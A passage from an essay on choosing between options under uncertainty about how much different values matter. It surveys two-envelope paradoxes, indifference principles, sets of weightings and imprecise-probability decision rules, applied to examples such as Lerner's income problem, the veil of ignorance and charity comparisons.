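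This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and someone picks one at random. Call the amount in her envelope x. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so she should apparently swap. But by the same reasoning, she should then swap back. The mistake is that x stands for different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, she is equally likely to gain or lose £10 by swapping, so on average she gains nothing.

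Brian Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering) raises the problem for comparisons between kinds of mind. Suppose someone can spare either one human or two elephants some pain. She has a credence of 0.5 that all animals count equally and 0.5 that they count in proportion to brain size. For simplicity, Tomasik supposes that an elephant counts for a quarter as much as a human on the second view. If the human's value is set at 1, the two elephants together are worth either 2 or 1/2, which averages 1.25, so she should help the elephants. If the two elephants' combined value is set at 1 instead, the human is worth either 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so she should help the human.

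Tomasik thinks the decision-maker can solve the problem if her uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose she cares only about pleasure, measured by the activity of certain neurons. She knows that a human has 1 unit of it, and thinks two elephants are equally likely to have 1/2 or 2 units between them. The elephants' expected total is then 1.25 units, so she should favour them. The reverse calculation goes wrong because it uses the elephants' unknown amount as its unit.

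But if she knows all the facts about the brains and is unsure how much they matter, she is averaging two different value functions, and each has an arbitrary unit. If she multiplies all the values on the view that favours the human by 1,000, the human's average value is 500.5, against 251 for the elephants. Tomasik thinks no multiplier is correct, and concludes that people shouldn't average over weights they are morally uncertain about. He would rather treat the views as factions that bargain over how to divide resources. Giving each view a scale from 0 to 1, much as Lockhart proposed, makes the human and the elephants tie.

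The choice of unit can even determine whether something is good or bad. In another of Tomasik's examples, Jim has a fairly happy life until he dies of cancer at 23. On one view, his life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, and on another, the reverse. If his happiness counts as 10 on both views, his suffering counts as −1 on the first and −100 on the second, and his life averages −40.5. If his suffering instead counts as −1 on both, his happiness counts as 10 on the first and 0.1 on the second, and his life averages 4.05.

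### Fixing the unit by what one knows best

The natural reply is that a person can treat the value of a familiar unit as fixed and put all her uncertainty into the unfamiliar one. She knows from her own experience how bad a headache is, and no discovery about brains will make past headaches any better or worse. It is as if she had opened her envelope and found £10. If she still thinks the other envelope is equally likely to contain £5 or £20, she gains £2.50 on average by swapping, and she has no similar reason to swap back.

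This reply works well when the unfamiliar thing may be more or less of something she already knows. If she wonders how much pain an unfamiliar animal feels, she can compare its pain with her own, and her uncertainty is factual. The reply is less convincing for an experience unlike any human one. Suppose she learns that w is 0.1. She may have learned that unfamiliar units matter less than she thought, or that familiar units matter more. Fixing the familiar unit assumes, as Tarsney's method did, that she has always learned the first.

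She may also have more than one familiar value to choose from. Suppose she isn't sure whether satisfying a certain desire matters half as much as a certain pleasure or twice as much. Whichever value she fixes, the other is 1.25 times as large on average. She knows both from experience, so she can't use familiarity to decide which to fix. Fixing the familiar unit is still the best way to choose a unit when only one dimension is familiar, as in the running example. But she still has to choose a prior, because in familiar units B still wins with two of the priors in the table and A wins with the third.

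### Dividing a dimension

Giving every value dimension the same weight avoids the choice between w and r, but the weights then depend on how many dimensions there are. With two familiar dimensions and one unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar dimension gets a third of the weight. If the person describes the unfamiliar one as two dimensions, those two together get half.

Suppose the familiar dimensions are pleasure and fairness, and the unfamiliar one is how well a copied mind's recordings preserve its past. Option C scores (6, 6, 0) and option D scores (3, 3, 5). With equal weights, C wins with an average of 4 to D's 3.67. But a recording can be accurate without being easy to search, so the evaluator might count accuracy and ease of searching separately. If D scores 5 on both and C scores 0 on both, D now wins by 4 to 3, even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about the recordings or about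 what matters.

She could also divide the familiar dimensions, separating pleasures of the body from pleasures of the mind. If she keeps the recordings as a single dimension, the unfamiliar share falls to a quarter. Such divisions are likely in practice, because people can draw more distinctions among things they know well. Equal weighting then gives unfamiliar values less weight simply because people know less about them.

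Equal credences have the same problem, because they depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the possibilities are that an unfamiliar experience matters or that it doesn't, each gets a credence of 1/2. If they are that it is good, bad or neutral, each gets 1/3, so the credence that it matters rises to 2/3.

Some defenders of the principle of indifference, including John Maynard Keynes according to Eva, hold that only certain divisions count. In the cube factory, for example, one might apply the principle to four equal ranges of area, because they are finer than two ranges of length, and work out the probabilities for lengths from those. But eight ranges of volume are finer still, and a continuous quantity has no finest division. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, describes the principle as giving equal prior probability to propositions that are similar in a certain respect.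 It is hard to explain what should count as similar.

Requiring that each value dimension be able to vary while the others stay the same would stop someone from counting one thing twice under two names. It wouldn't stop them from splitting one dimension into several, since accuracy and ease of searching can vary independently, as can the two kinds of pleasure. Hedden and Muñoz's condition, that an improvement along a dimension makes the outcome better, doesn't help either, since the whole and its parts can all meet it. She could instead give the recordings a fixed weight and divide it among their parts, as MacAskill and colleagues do with the sizes of options. Further divisions would then change nothing, but she would first have to decide which groups of dimensions deserve equal weight.

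### Indifference without numbers

Eva keeps the idea of treating possibilities alike but gives up numerical credences. He considers people who judge only whether they are more confident of one claim than another or equally confident of both. One could then say that someone without evidence should be equally confident of every possibility in any division. This rule is consistent, and Eva shows that it amounts to Norton's account of ignorance. But it has the odd result that, in the cube factory, a person without evidence would be as confident that a face is between 1 and 2 cm² as that it is between 1 and 4 cm². If she had a free bet that paid $1 million in the first case, she would refuse to pay even a cent to exchange it for one that paid the same in the second, although the new bet would win whenever the old one did.

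Eva therefore prefers a principle on which someone with no evidence makes no comparison between the possibilities in a division, so she is neither more confident of one than of another nor equally confident of them. He proves that, given a few weak conditions, she will then make only the comparisons that logic requires. For example, she will be more confident that a face is between 1 and 4 cm² than that it is between 1 and 2 cm², because the narrower claim entails the wider one.

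This principle gives the same results on every scale. "w is above 0.375" and "r is below 2.67" are the same claim, and she will not compare it with its negation however she expresses it. But she also has no basis to calculate an expected value, so she can't rank A and B. She can only prefer options that are better whatever w is, such as (9, 12) over A. She can't even rank (9.19, 8) against A, although it is better whenever w is above 0.10125. Eva's principle therefore avoids the paradoxes, but she can no longer choose between A and B, which was the main attraction of equal weights. In practice, the principle is much closer to keeping a set of weightings.

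### White's reply

White, who defended equal credences by appealing to evidential symmetry, replies that the paradoxes trouble everyone, including people who reject the principle of indifference. Suppose someone has no more reason to think that a cube's edge is under 1 cm than that it is between 1 and 2 cm, and no more reason to favour any of the four ranges of face area over another. An edge under 1 cm means a face under 1 cm², and an edge between 1 and 2 cm means a face between 1 and 4 cm². Her reasons for "under 1 cm²" therefore match both her reasons for "between 1 and 2 cm²" and her reasons for "between 1 and 4 cm²". But she plainly has more reason to believe "between 1 and 4 cm²" than "between 1 and 2 cm²".

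This argument doesn't involve credences, so the principle of indifference can't be the source of the problem. White concludes that at least one of the judgements of symmetry must be false. In the running example, someone who accepts this would say that her reasons can't be symmetrical over both w and r, even if she can't tell which judgement is mistaken.

The argument assumes that if reasons for P match reasons for Q, and reasons for Q match reasons for R, then reasons for P match reasons for R. This is true if "match" means that the reasons are equally strong, but not if it only means that neither claim has more support, because the reasons may be impossible to compare. Two things that are each incomparable with a third may still be comparable with each other. The small-improvement test showed this for options, and on Eva's account it is also true of claims. A person can therefore accept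 all the judgements about the cubes without contradiction.

White can insist that the reasons be equally strong, but having no intuition about w doesn't show that they are. Even if he is right that one of the symmetries is false, she still has to know which one before she can use the principle. His reply may show that the principle isn't contradictory, but it gives her no basis for choosing between 11.4 and 9.05.

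### Whether sets escape

A set of weightings avoids the problem of scale once its limits are fixed. Weights from 0.1 to 1 correspond to exchange rates from 1 to 10, and the set contains them all without giving any one more credence than another. It also avoids the problem of units as long as the person only asks whether one option is better on every weighting, because changing the unit never changes which option is better on a given weighting.

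But she needs some basis for the limits. Suppose she thinks the original range includes some implausible extremes, and cuts a tenth of its length from each end. If she does this with w, the new range is 0.19 to 0.91. If she does it with r, the new range is 1.9 to 9.1, which corresponds to values of w from 0.11 to 0.53. The option (5.5, 8) beats A when w is above 0.5625, so it is unranked against A on the first range and worse than A on the second. A and B are unranked against each other on both ranges.

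She might avoid limits by treating every division of the possibilities alike and giving every possibility the same range of probabilities. Eva reports that the philosopher Susanna Rinard found serious problems with this. If the range is everything from 0 to 1, people are indifferent between claims that they should clearly distinguish. If it is narrower, the probabilities become incoherent. For example, eight separate ranges of cube volumes can't all have a probability of at least 0.2, because the total would be at least 1.6. Any lower limit above zero fails in the same way once there are enough possibilities.

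Sets of weights don't avoid the problem of division either. Suppose she gives pleasure and fairness a weight of 1 each, and thinks the recordings have a weight between 0.7 and 1. Option D (3, 3, 5) is then worth at most 11, and C (6, 6, 0) is worth 12, so C is better on every weighting. If she counts the recordings' accuracy and ease of searching separately, each with a weight between 0.7 and 1, D is worth at least 13 and is better on every weighting. To prevent this, she has to notice that the weights of the parts should add up to the weight of the whole.

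Units matter again when she wants to choose between unranked options by comparing how much she could lose. In familiar units, she could lose at most 5 by choosing A, if w is 1, and at most 2.2 by choosing B, if w is 0.1, so B looks safer. In unfamiliar units, she could still lose at most 5 by choosing A, but she could lose as much as 22 by choosing B, so A looks safer. Carr's requirement that all weightings change units together makes such comparisons meaningful once she has chosen how to line the weightings up, but it doesn't determine whether she should line them up by the familiar unit or the unfamiliar one.

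## Rules for choosing with a set, tested on dividing an income

Someone who keeps a set of weightings leaves option A (10, 0) and option B (7, 8) unranked, but she may still have to take one of them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. They designed them for sets of probability functions, but the formulas work for sets of weightings too. Let M be the set, and let Vₘ(a) be the value (or expected value) of option a according to member m. In the running example, M has one member for each w from 0.1 to 1. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares five rules:

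| Rule | It permits option a if | In words | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | min Vₘ(a) ≥ min Vₘ(b) for every option b | a has the best worst case | A, by 10 to 7.8 |
| Γ-maximax | max Vₘ(a) ≥ max Vₘ(b) for every b | a has the best best case | B, by 15 to 10 |
| E-admissibility | for some m, Vₘ(a) ≥ Vₘ(b) for every b | a is best according to at least one member | A or B |
| Maximality | for every b, Vₘ(a) ≥ Vₘ(b) for some m | no single rival beats a according to every member | A or B |
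| Interval dominance | max Vₘ(a) ≥ min Vₘ(b) for every b | no rival's worst case is better than a's best case | A or B |

Γ is a traditional symbol for the set of probability functions. If the set has only one member, all five rules require her to choose the option with the highest value.

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, but adding a third can make them disagree. Option C (8, 5) is better than A when w is above 0.4 and better than B when w is below 1/3. Neither A nor B is better than C at every w, so maximality permits C. But for any given w, at least one of them is better than C, so E-admissibility excludes it.

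Troffaes sees an advantage for E-admissibility here, because someone can do better than an option like C by choosing at random. If she takes A with probability 0.35 and B otherwise, she gets 8.05 familiar and 5.2 unfamiliar units on average, more of both than C gives her. No such mixture can beat an E-admissible option on every weighting. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that E-admissibility makes the comparison between two options depend on what else is available. It permits C when either A or B is the only alternative, but not when both are available. This objection is weaker if she can randomise, because adding B then also adds mixtures of A and B that are better than C.

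Interval dominance is the most permissive of the five. It would even permit (6, 8), which is worse than B by 1 on every weighting, because their ranges of values overlap. Troffaes removes such options before applying any rule, but still thinks interval dominance arguably permits too many. Its main advantage is speed, since it takes 2n calculations for n options, while maximality takes n² − n.

Γ-maximin has the opposite problem. It usually selects a single option even for someone who is completely ignorant, and that option may not be best according to any member of the set. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. Γ-maximin selects the third because it has the highest minimum expected value, but at every probability one of the others has a higher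 expected value. Some theorists therefore apply Γ-maximin only to the E-admissible options. This combined rule selects the bet that pays 3 or 2.

For weights, both Γ rules have the further drawback that their choices depend on the unit. In unfamiliar units, A is worth between 10 and 100 and B between 15 and 78, so Γ-maximin switches from A to B and Γ-maximax from B to A. Interval dominance has the same problem. When (9, 12) is available, it excludes A in familiar units but permits A in unfamiliar units, where the two ranges overlap. E-admissibility and maximality avoid this problem because they only compare options within one weighting at a time. The problem doesn't arise for sets of probability functions if the value of each outcome is already on a fixed scale.

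### Lerner's problem

In the 1940s, the economist Abba Lerner posed a problem in which these rules lead to very different choices. A planner has to divide a fixed sum of money among n people. She knows the group's n utility functions, each giving the welfare that one person would get from any given income, but not which function belongs to whom.

Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, uses a version of Lerner's theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1973. Besides the fixed total, it makes three assumptions:

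- Each person's utility function is concave, meaning that an extra dollar never adds more welfare than the dollar before it.
- Social welfare W rises with people's utilities, does not depend on which person has which utility, and is also concave, so that evening out utilities never makes things worse.
- Every way of matching utility functions to people is equally likely.

There are n! possible matchings. If F(yₖ) is the social welfare that a division y produces under matching k, its expected social welfare is:

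E(y) = (1/n!) Σ F(yₖ)

The theorem states that no division has a higher expected social welfare than the equal one. The proof is short when two people share $100. Write F(a, b) for social welfare when the person with the first utility function gets a and the other gets b. If the planner gives one person y and the other 100 − y, the result is F(y, 100 − y) or F(100 − y, y), with equal probability. The equal split is halfway between these two divisions. Since F is concave:

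F(50, 50) ≥ ½F(y, 100 − y) + ½F(100 − y, y)

The right-hand side is the expected social welfare of the unequal division.

In Stewart's example, one person's utility is x, the number of dollars received, and the other's is √x. Social welfare is the sum of the two. Splitting $100 equally yields 50 + √50, or about 57.07, regardless of which person has which function. If the planner gives $99.75 to one person and $0.25 to the other, the total is 100.25 if the first person's utility is x, but only about 10.24 if it is √x. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected total is about 55.24, so the equal split is better.

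*Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (Thistle, 2007) calls the equal odds Lerner's most controversial assumption. The economist I. M. D. Little objected in 1950 that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow", and J. de V. Graaff made the same complaint in 1957.

Sen showed that the planner can reach the same result without probabilities. He assumed instead that anyone might have any of the utility functions, and that no function falls without limit. The equal split then has the highest minimum social welfare, because every unequal division risks giving the larger share to someone who gains less from it. If she splits the $100 into $60 and $40, total utility could be as low as 47.75.

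This replaces a disputed assumption with a rule that is also disputed. Suppose one option gives a millionth of a unit in each of 100 possible cases. Another gives a tenth of that in the first case and 10⁶⁰ units in each of the other 99. Maximin selects the first option. This looks absurd, although Stewart points out that such choices are very hard to judge if one has no idea how probable the cases are.

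### Allowing every probability

Stewart keeps probabilities but drops the equal odds. The probability that a given person has a given utility function can now be anything from 0 to 1. Evidence could not narrow such a set, but this planner makes a single choice and has nothing to learn. The table gives the results, including those for the combined rule:

| Rule | Does it permit the equal split? | Does it require it? |
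|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Yes | Yes, if W is strictly quasi-concave |
| Γ-maximax | Not in general | No |
| E-admissibility | Yes | Not in general |
| E-admissibility, then Γ-maximin | Yes | Yes, if W is strictly concave |
| Maximality | Yes | Not in general |
| Interval dominance | Yes | Not in general |

In the $100 example, Γ-maximax forbids the equal split and selects the split of $99.75 and $0.25, which could produce a total utility of 100.25, the highest possible for any division. E-admissibility permits both splits. The lopsided split is best if the person who gets the larger share certainly has the utility function x, and the equal split is best at equal odds, which are still in the set.

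The equal split only just qualifies, because it is best only at equal odds. If the probability that the first person's utility is x were 0.52, the best division would give that person about $85. If the planner knew that this probability was at least 0.51, all five rules would exclude the equal split, because giving the first person $70 would have an expected value of at least 57.29. The case for equality therefore depends on symmetrical ignorance about the two people, not just a lot of uncertainty.

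Γ-maximin does not require an equal split, even under complete ignorance. If both people had the utility function x, every division would give a total utility of 100. The rule does require an equal split if W is strictly quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions of utility is always better than the worse of the two. The combined rule requires it if W is strictly concave, meaning that the value of the mixture is always higher than the average value of the two distributions.

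The economist Peter Diamond gave an example that supports such assumptions. Two people want an indivisible item. If we add up utilities, giving it to the first person is as good as tossing a coin for it, but the coin gives the second person a fair chance. Sen replied that the example shows at most that simple addition sometimes fails.

Strict concavity still does not make the more permissive rules require an equal split. Stewart illustrates this with the square root of total utility, but that function is not strictly concave, because moving utility from one person to another leaves it unchanged. The sum of the square roots of the two people's utilities is strictly concave and gives the same result. With this sum, the equal split yields 9.73 and the lopsided split yields either 10.69 or 3.66, so Γ-maximax still rejects the equal split and the other permissive rules do not require it.

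The planner is equally ignorant in all these cases, yet different rules require, permit or forbid the same division. Her choice of rule can therefore matter as much as how she represents her ignorance. Little and Graaff were right that equality does not follow from ignorance alone, but wrong that nothing can follow from ignorance combined with a rule.

A similar problem can arise with weights. Suppose someone can produce 10 units across two unfamiliar dimensions, and knows that one has a weight of 1 and the other 0.2, but not which is which. Five units of each are worth 6 in either case, and ten units of one are worth 10 or 2. If she allows every probability of which dimension has the higher weight, Γ-maximin requires the even division, Γ-maximax forbids it, and the other three rules permit both the even division and ten units of one. This does not help with A and B, whose dimensions are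 not interchangeable because she knows that a familiar unit is worth at least as much as an unfamiliar one.

### Equal chances behind the veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that just institutions are those that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society or their talents. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar test in the 1950s but drew a different conclusion. In his version, someone choosing between social systems assumes she has an equal chance, 1/n, of being each of the n people in society and maximises expected utility, so she prefers the system with the highest average utility.

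Rawls accepted that if people behind the veil used probabilities at all, equal ones would be reasonable. But he refused to use probabilities without empirical evidence for them. He thought people should instead choose the system in which the worst-off person does best. Sen's maximin theorem also uses a worst case, but that case is the lowest possible level of welfare for society as a whole.

Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires her to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. He also objected on moral grounds that if there is only enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients, Rawls's principle requires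 giving it to the one who is also dying of cancer, although the other could recover completely.

Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone can choose one of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If she takes the first, she is acting as if the probability of a win is at least 1/2, and if she takes the second, as if it is at most 1/2. In the same way, someone who follows maximin is acting as if the worst outcome is almost certain.

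Someone with a set of probabilities can answer that her choice need not reveal a credence. If her set includes probabilities on both sides of 1/2, E-admissibility and maximality permit either bet, and she can pick one. These two rules neither require a single assignment of subjective probabilities nor resemble maximin, which Harsanyi thought were the only alternatives. He also appealed to proofs that anyone who satisfies a few postulates of rationality must act as if maximising expected utility. The two postulates he quotes are that preferences should be transitive and that a better prize is preferable at the same odds. She can accept both, but she rejects a further assumption of such proofs, that a rational person must rank every pair of options.

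Harsanyi also defended equal chances without relying on the principle of indifference. He said that they can express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same initial weight. This is a good reason for treating people equally, but it doesn't carry over to value dimensions. A person can complain if her interests count for less than someone else's, but nobody is treated unfairly just because an unfamiliar kind of experience has a low weight.

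Gajdos and Kandil (2007), in *The ignorant observer*, represent ignorance behind the veil by the set of all probabilities of being each person. From this and several further conditions on preference, they derive a mixture of the two views:

V(y) = θ × (lowest utility) + (1 − θ) × (average utility)

Each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and θ runs from 0, which corresponds to Harsanyi's view, to 1, which corresponds to Rawls's. If one society gives two people utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.4, the first is better when θ is below 1/3 and the second when θ is above it. Gajdos and Kandil conclude that impartiality alone is not enough to choose between Harsanyi and Rawls. They favour an intermediate θ, which represents some aversion to unknown probabilities, but admit that one of their conditions is open to dispute.

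An analogous formula for the running example would mix B's lowest value, 7.8, with its average under a flat prior, 11.4. B would then beat A when θ is below about 0.39. But the person would have to choose θ as well as a scale for the flat prior, so the formula adds another number she may have no intuition about.

*Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) also gives unknown probabilities a role. Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one that has either two heads or two tails, although they are equally confident of heads with either coin. Stefánsson argues that if it is reasonable to prefer known probabilities behind the veil, the veil argument supports a form of egalitarianism that differs from both Rawls's and Harsanyi's views. He allows that one could instead conclude that the veil of ignorance cannot settle the matter, because its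 results depend so heavily on details of the model.

### Maximality and charitable priorities

Mogensen uses maximality to question some common views about which charities do the most good. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, the wish-granting charity in the earlier example of bracketing. The average wish costs about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that spending between $757 and $3,197 on bed nets could do as much good as saving a young child's life. If only these direct effects count, the malaria charity is clearly better.

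But Mogensen argues that direct effects make up very little of the difference in expected value. Bed nets, for example, have uncertain effects on population, and a larger population may damage the environment or speed up innovation, which could slightly change the risk of human extinction. The future could contain so many people that changing this risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point might outweigh all the direct benefits.

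These are cases of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Mogensen thinks a rational person's set of probability functions should therefore be wide enough to include at least one that favours Make-A-Wish. If so, maximality permits her to give to either charity, even if she cares only about doing the most good. He expects the same result for the other health charities that GiveWell recommends. He also doubts that efforts to prevent extinction do better, because there is little evidence that they work.

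He cannot prove that her set must be so wide, and relies on the intuition that the evidence is too ambiguous for a narrower one. He claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, not that it is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

E-admissibility and maximality give the same answer when the two charities are the only options, but E-admissibility might exclude Make-A-Wish if there were more. A probability function that favours Make-A-Wish because it treats population growth as harmful would probably favour a charity that supports family planning even more. If every function that favours Make-A-Wish over bed nets favours some third charity even more, E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish. Maximality still permits it unless one particular charity is better according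 to every function. Mogensen is unsure whether suitable alternatives exist, since family planning programmes may also have unforeseen effects.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that altruists cannot compare the expected value of their strategies because they cannot conceive of many relevant futures. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that this conclusion depends on maximality, which rules out an action only if every member of the set ranks some alternative above it. Suppose one action would certainly prevent no torture, and the effect of another could be anywhere from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group. Maximality permits either. But if slight new evidence ruled out the added nanosecond, maximality would require the second action. According to the essay,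 it is implausible that such weak evidence should matter so much when the strong evidence before it made no difference.

*A note against the maximality rule* similarly criticizes the rule for using only the extremes of a range. If the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction is between 0.45 and 0.65, maximality may permit both supporting and opposing a pause, as it would if the probability were exactly 0.5. The comparison is inexact, because a small extra benefit on one side would settle the choice at exactly 0.5 but might not with the wider range. Still, maximality does ignore that most of the range is above 0.5.

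A commenter on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* replies that this fact may mean nothing. Each function is in the set because the person's evidence does not exclude it, and the set doesn't show whether some members are more plausible than others, or whether one that ranks the options differently from the others is an outlier. This is a good reply if she favours no member over any other. But if she thinks that weights near 0.1 are less plausible than the rest, the set alone leaves out part of what she believes.

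The essay suggests that betterness comes in degrees and offers, as one simple possibility, a rule that compares the midpoints of the options' ranges. A judge in the essay competition objects that adding the same background effects to both options can reverse the rule's result. Suppose four probability functions value one option at 1, −1, −1 and −1 and another at 0, 0, 0 and −2. The first has the higher midpoint, 0 against −1. If the background adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to each option's values, the midpoints become −1 and 0, so the rule now favours the second option. The essay's author replies that this may be acceptable, because the background affects what people should expect from each option as a whole.

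In the running example, the midpoint rule selects B by 11.4 to 10, the same figures that the flat prior over w gives. In unfamiliar units, the midpoints are 55 for A and 46.5 for B, so the rule selects A.

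## Learning about values and choosing in sequence

Unlike the planner in Lerner's problem, someone with no intuition about w may hope to learn more before she chooses between option A (10, 0) and option B (7, 8), and she may have several choices to make. Critics argue that sets of probabilities work badly both for learning and for making a series of choices, and most of their arguments also apply to sets of weights.

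### Sets that cannot learn

Suppose the person knows that w is either 0.2 or 0.8 but has no idea how likely each is. Her set then contains every credence x in the higher weight, from 0 to 1. She learns something that is nine times as likely if w is 0.8 as if it is 0.2, and each member of the set changes by Bayes's rule:

new credence = 9x/(1 + 8x)

A member that started at 0.5 moves to 0.9, and one that started at 0.1 moves to 0.5. But members at 0 and 1 stay there, and every number in between is still some member's credence. The range is still 0 to 1, so B is still worth anything from 8.6 to 13.4. Stronger evidence wouldn't narrow the range. If the evidence were a million times as likely on the higher weight, a member that started at one in a million would end at about 0.5, and members that started lower would end lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this effect, which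 philosophers call belief inertia, occurs with any two rival hypotheses.

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce. Someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and then sees it land heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. This looks like excellent evidence that the coin is close to fair, but her credence that the next flip will land heads still ranges from 0 to 1. Joyce accepts this result. He thinks people can't learn from evidence without some prior view of how it should change their minds, and she has none. The statistician Peter Walley also accepts it, but adds that a set of priors nearly as wide can give reasonable results.

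Vallinder proves that excluding extreme credences is not enough to allow learning. His proof uses beta distributions, a family of priors with two parameters, α and β, that work like heads and tails the person has already seen. After h heads in n flips, her credence in heads on the next flip is (α + h)/(α + β + n). Suppose every member of the set must start with a credence between 0.2 and 0.8. A member with α = 3,000 and β = 1,000 starts at 0.75, and 500 heads in 1,000 flips move it only to 0.7. After any sequence of flips, every number between 0.2 and 0.8 is still the credence of some member. Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio of α to β would allow learning, but this seems to be a mistake. A member with larger parameters in the same 3 to 1 ratio would move even less, so the limit has to apply to α + β.

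Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes the sum. Call it s, and let α be any part of it, from none to all. If an outcome has occurred n times in N observations, the credence that it will occur next ranges from

n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s)

With s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before any flips, 0.5 to 0.67 after 6 heads in 10 flips, and 0.499 to 0.501 after 500 heads in 1,000 flips. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that belief inertia is therefore no problem for a large class of sets.

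The model also avoids one difficulty with dividing up possibilities. Suppose 6 of 10 marbles drawn from an urn are black. Someone who started with a flat prior over the proportions of black and other marbles has a credence of 7/12, or 0.58, that the next one is black. If she had started with a flat prior over the proportions of eleven colours, her credence would be 7/21, or 0.33. Walley's range is 0.5 to 0.67 in both cases, because his formula doesn't contain the number of colours.

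But someone has to choose s. After 6 heads in 10 flips, the range is 0.55 to 0.64 if s is 1, and 0.05 to 0.96 if s is 100. By choosing a small s, she excludes all stubborn priors before she has any evidence against them. Bradley says that a similar number in models with a single credence is arguably a matter of epistemic taste. But if s can be chosen by taste, it is harder to object to someone who prefers a single prior as a matter of taste.

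Vallinder argues that this problem is general. Joyce and others defend sets by arguing that a person's beliefs should be no more exact than her evidence, so her set should contain every credence function compatible with that evidence. Before she has any evidence, almost no function is ruled out, so she must start with a range of 0 to 1 for every claim that could be either true or false.

It is hard to see how she could narrow these ranges. She could if she knew the objective chances, but she can rarely observe them. She might infer that a coin is fair from its symmetrical shape, but only if she already believes that its size and the time of day make no difference. Her credence in any physical theory that implies this also ranges from 0 to 1. She can't defer to experts either, because her credence that they are experts has the same range. Vallinder concludes that her credence in a claim would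 stay completely imprecise unless her evidence entailed the claim or its negation. She could still be more confident of four heads in a row than of five, but she could make few other comparisons of this kind.

Vallinder considers several solutions. She could discard the members that gave a low probability to what she has learned, but the result might depend on the order in which she learned things, and she might discard every member. She could give some members more weight than others as evidence comes in. Or she could start with a smaller set because she prefers one. He thinks the last two are the most promising. But weighting the members brings back much of the structure of ordinary credences, and choosing a set by preference goes beyond the evidence, which was the objection to single credences.

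Levi, who raised the problem in 1980, has another solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, his theory gives each person a set of probabilities and a "corpus of knowledge", which contains everything she takes for granted, such as that she can see the colours of the marbles she draws. Levi held that inquirers may add a hypothesis to the corpus by inference if the information it offers is worth the risk of error. Someone could then accept that w is above 0.3 and drop all lower weights from her set, although her evidence does not entail this. But Levi also thought that exact credences are arbitrary when there is little evidence, so he has to explain why accepting a hypothesis is less arbitrary.

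This matters more for weights if w has a definite value, because a person who can never narrow her set then fails to learn something she could have learned. If w is indeterminate between 0.1 and 1, a set that stays the same is correct.

### Learning that widens the set

Evidence can also make a set wider, which philosophers call dilation. In an example from White, someone knows nothing about whether a claim X is true. White writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the coin so that nobody can see which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with "X" facing up.

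Before she saw the coin land, her credence in heads was 0.5. Now she knows that it shows heads if and only if X is true, so her credence in heads must equal her credence in X, which ranges from 0 to 1. The range would have been the same if "not X" had landed facing up. White objects that she knew in advance her credence would end up with this range, so it should have had that range from the start. It also seems odd that she should lose a well-founded credence because of a claim she knows nothing about.

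The same thing can happen with weights. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 that w is 0.2 and 0.5 that it is 0.8, so B is worth 11 on average and beats A. She then consults an adviser who claims to know which it is, but she has no idea whether he tends to be right or wrong. He says that w is 0.8. Her credence that w is 0.8 is now her credence that he is right, which ranges from 0 to 1, so A and B become unranked. The same would have happened if he had said 0.2. Someone with a flat prior over the adviser's reliability would keep a credence of 0.5 and still choose B.

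Joyce replies that the adviser's answer is irrelevant only to someone who thinks he is exactly as likely to be right as wrong. One member of the set may give him a 0.9 chance of being right, and another a 0.1 chance. If he says 0.8, the first member assigns high credence to the higher weight and the second to the lower one. If he says 0.2, the reverse happens. The range of credences is the same in both cases, but the sets are different because each credence belongs to a different member. The members agreed about w at first but disagreed about the adviser, so it is reasonable for their credences about w to diverge once he answers.

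This explains how a set can widen without any mistake in reasoning. But after consulting the adviser, the person can no longer choose. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice for someone with a single credence function. People with sets of credence functions don't have this guarantee.

### Two offers

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues against sets of credences using two bets, offered in sequence, on the same claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The first bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But if someone's credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has a positive expected value according to some members of her set and a negative one according to others.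 A permissive rule such as maximality therefore allows her to refuse both bets in turn.

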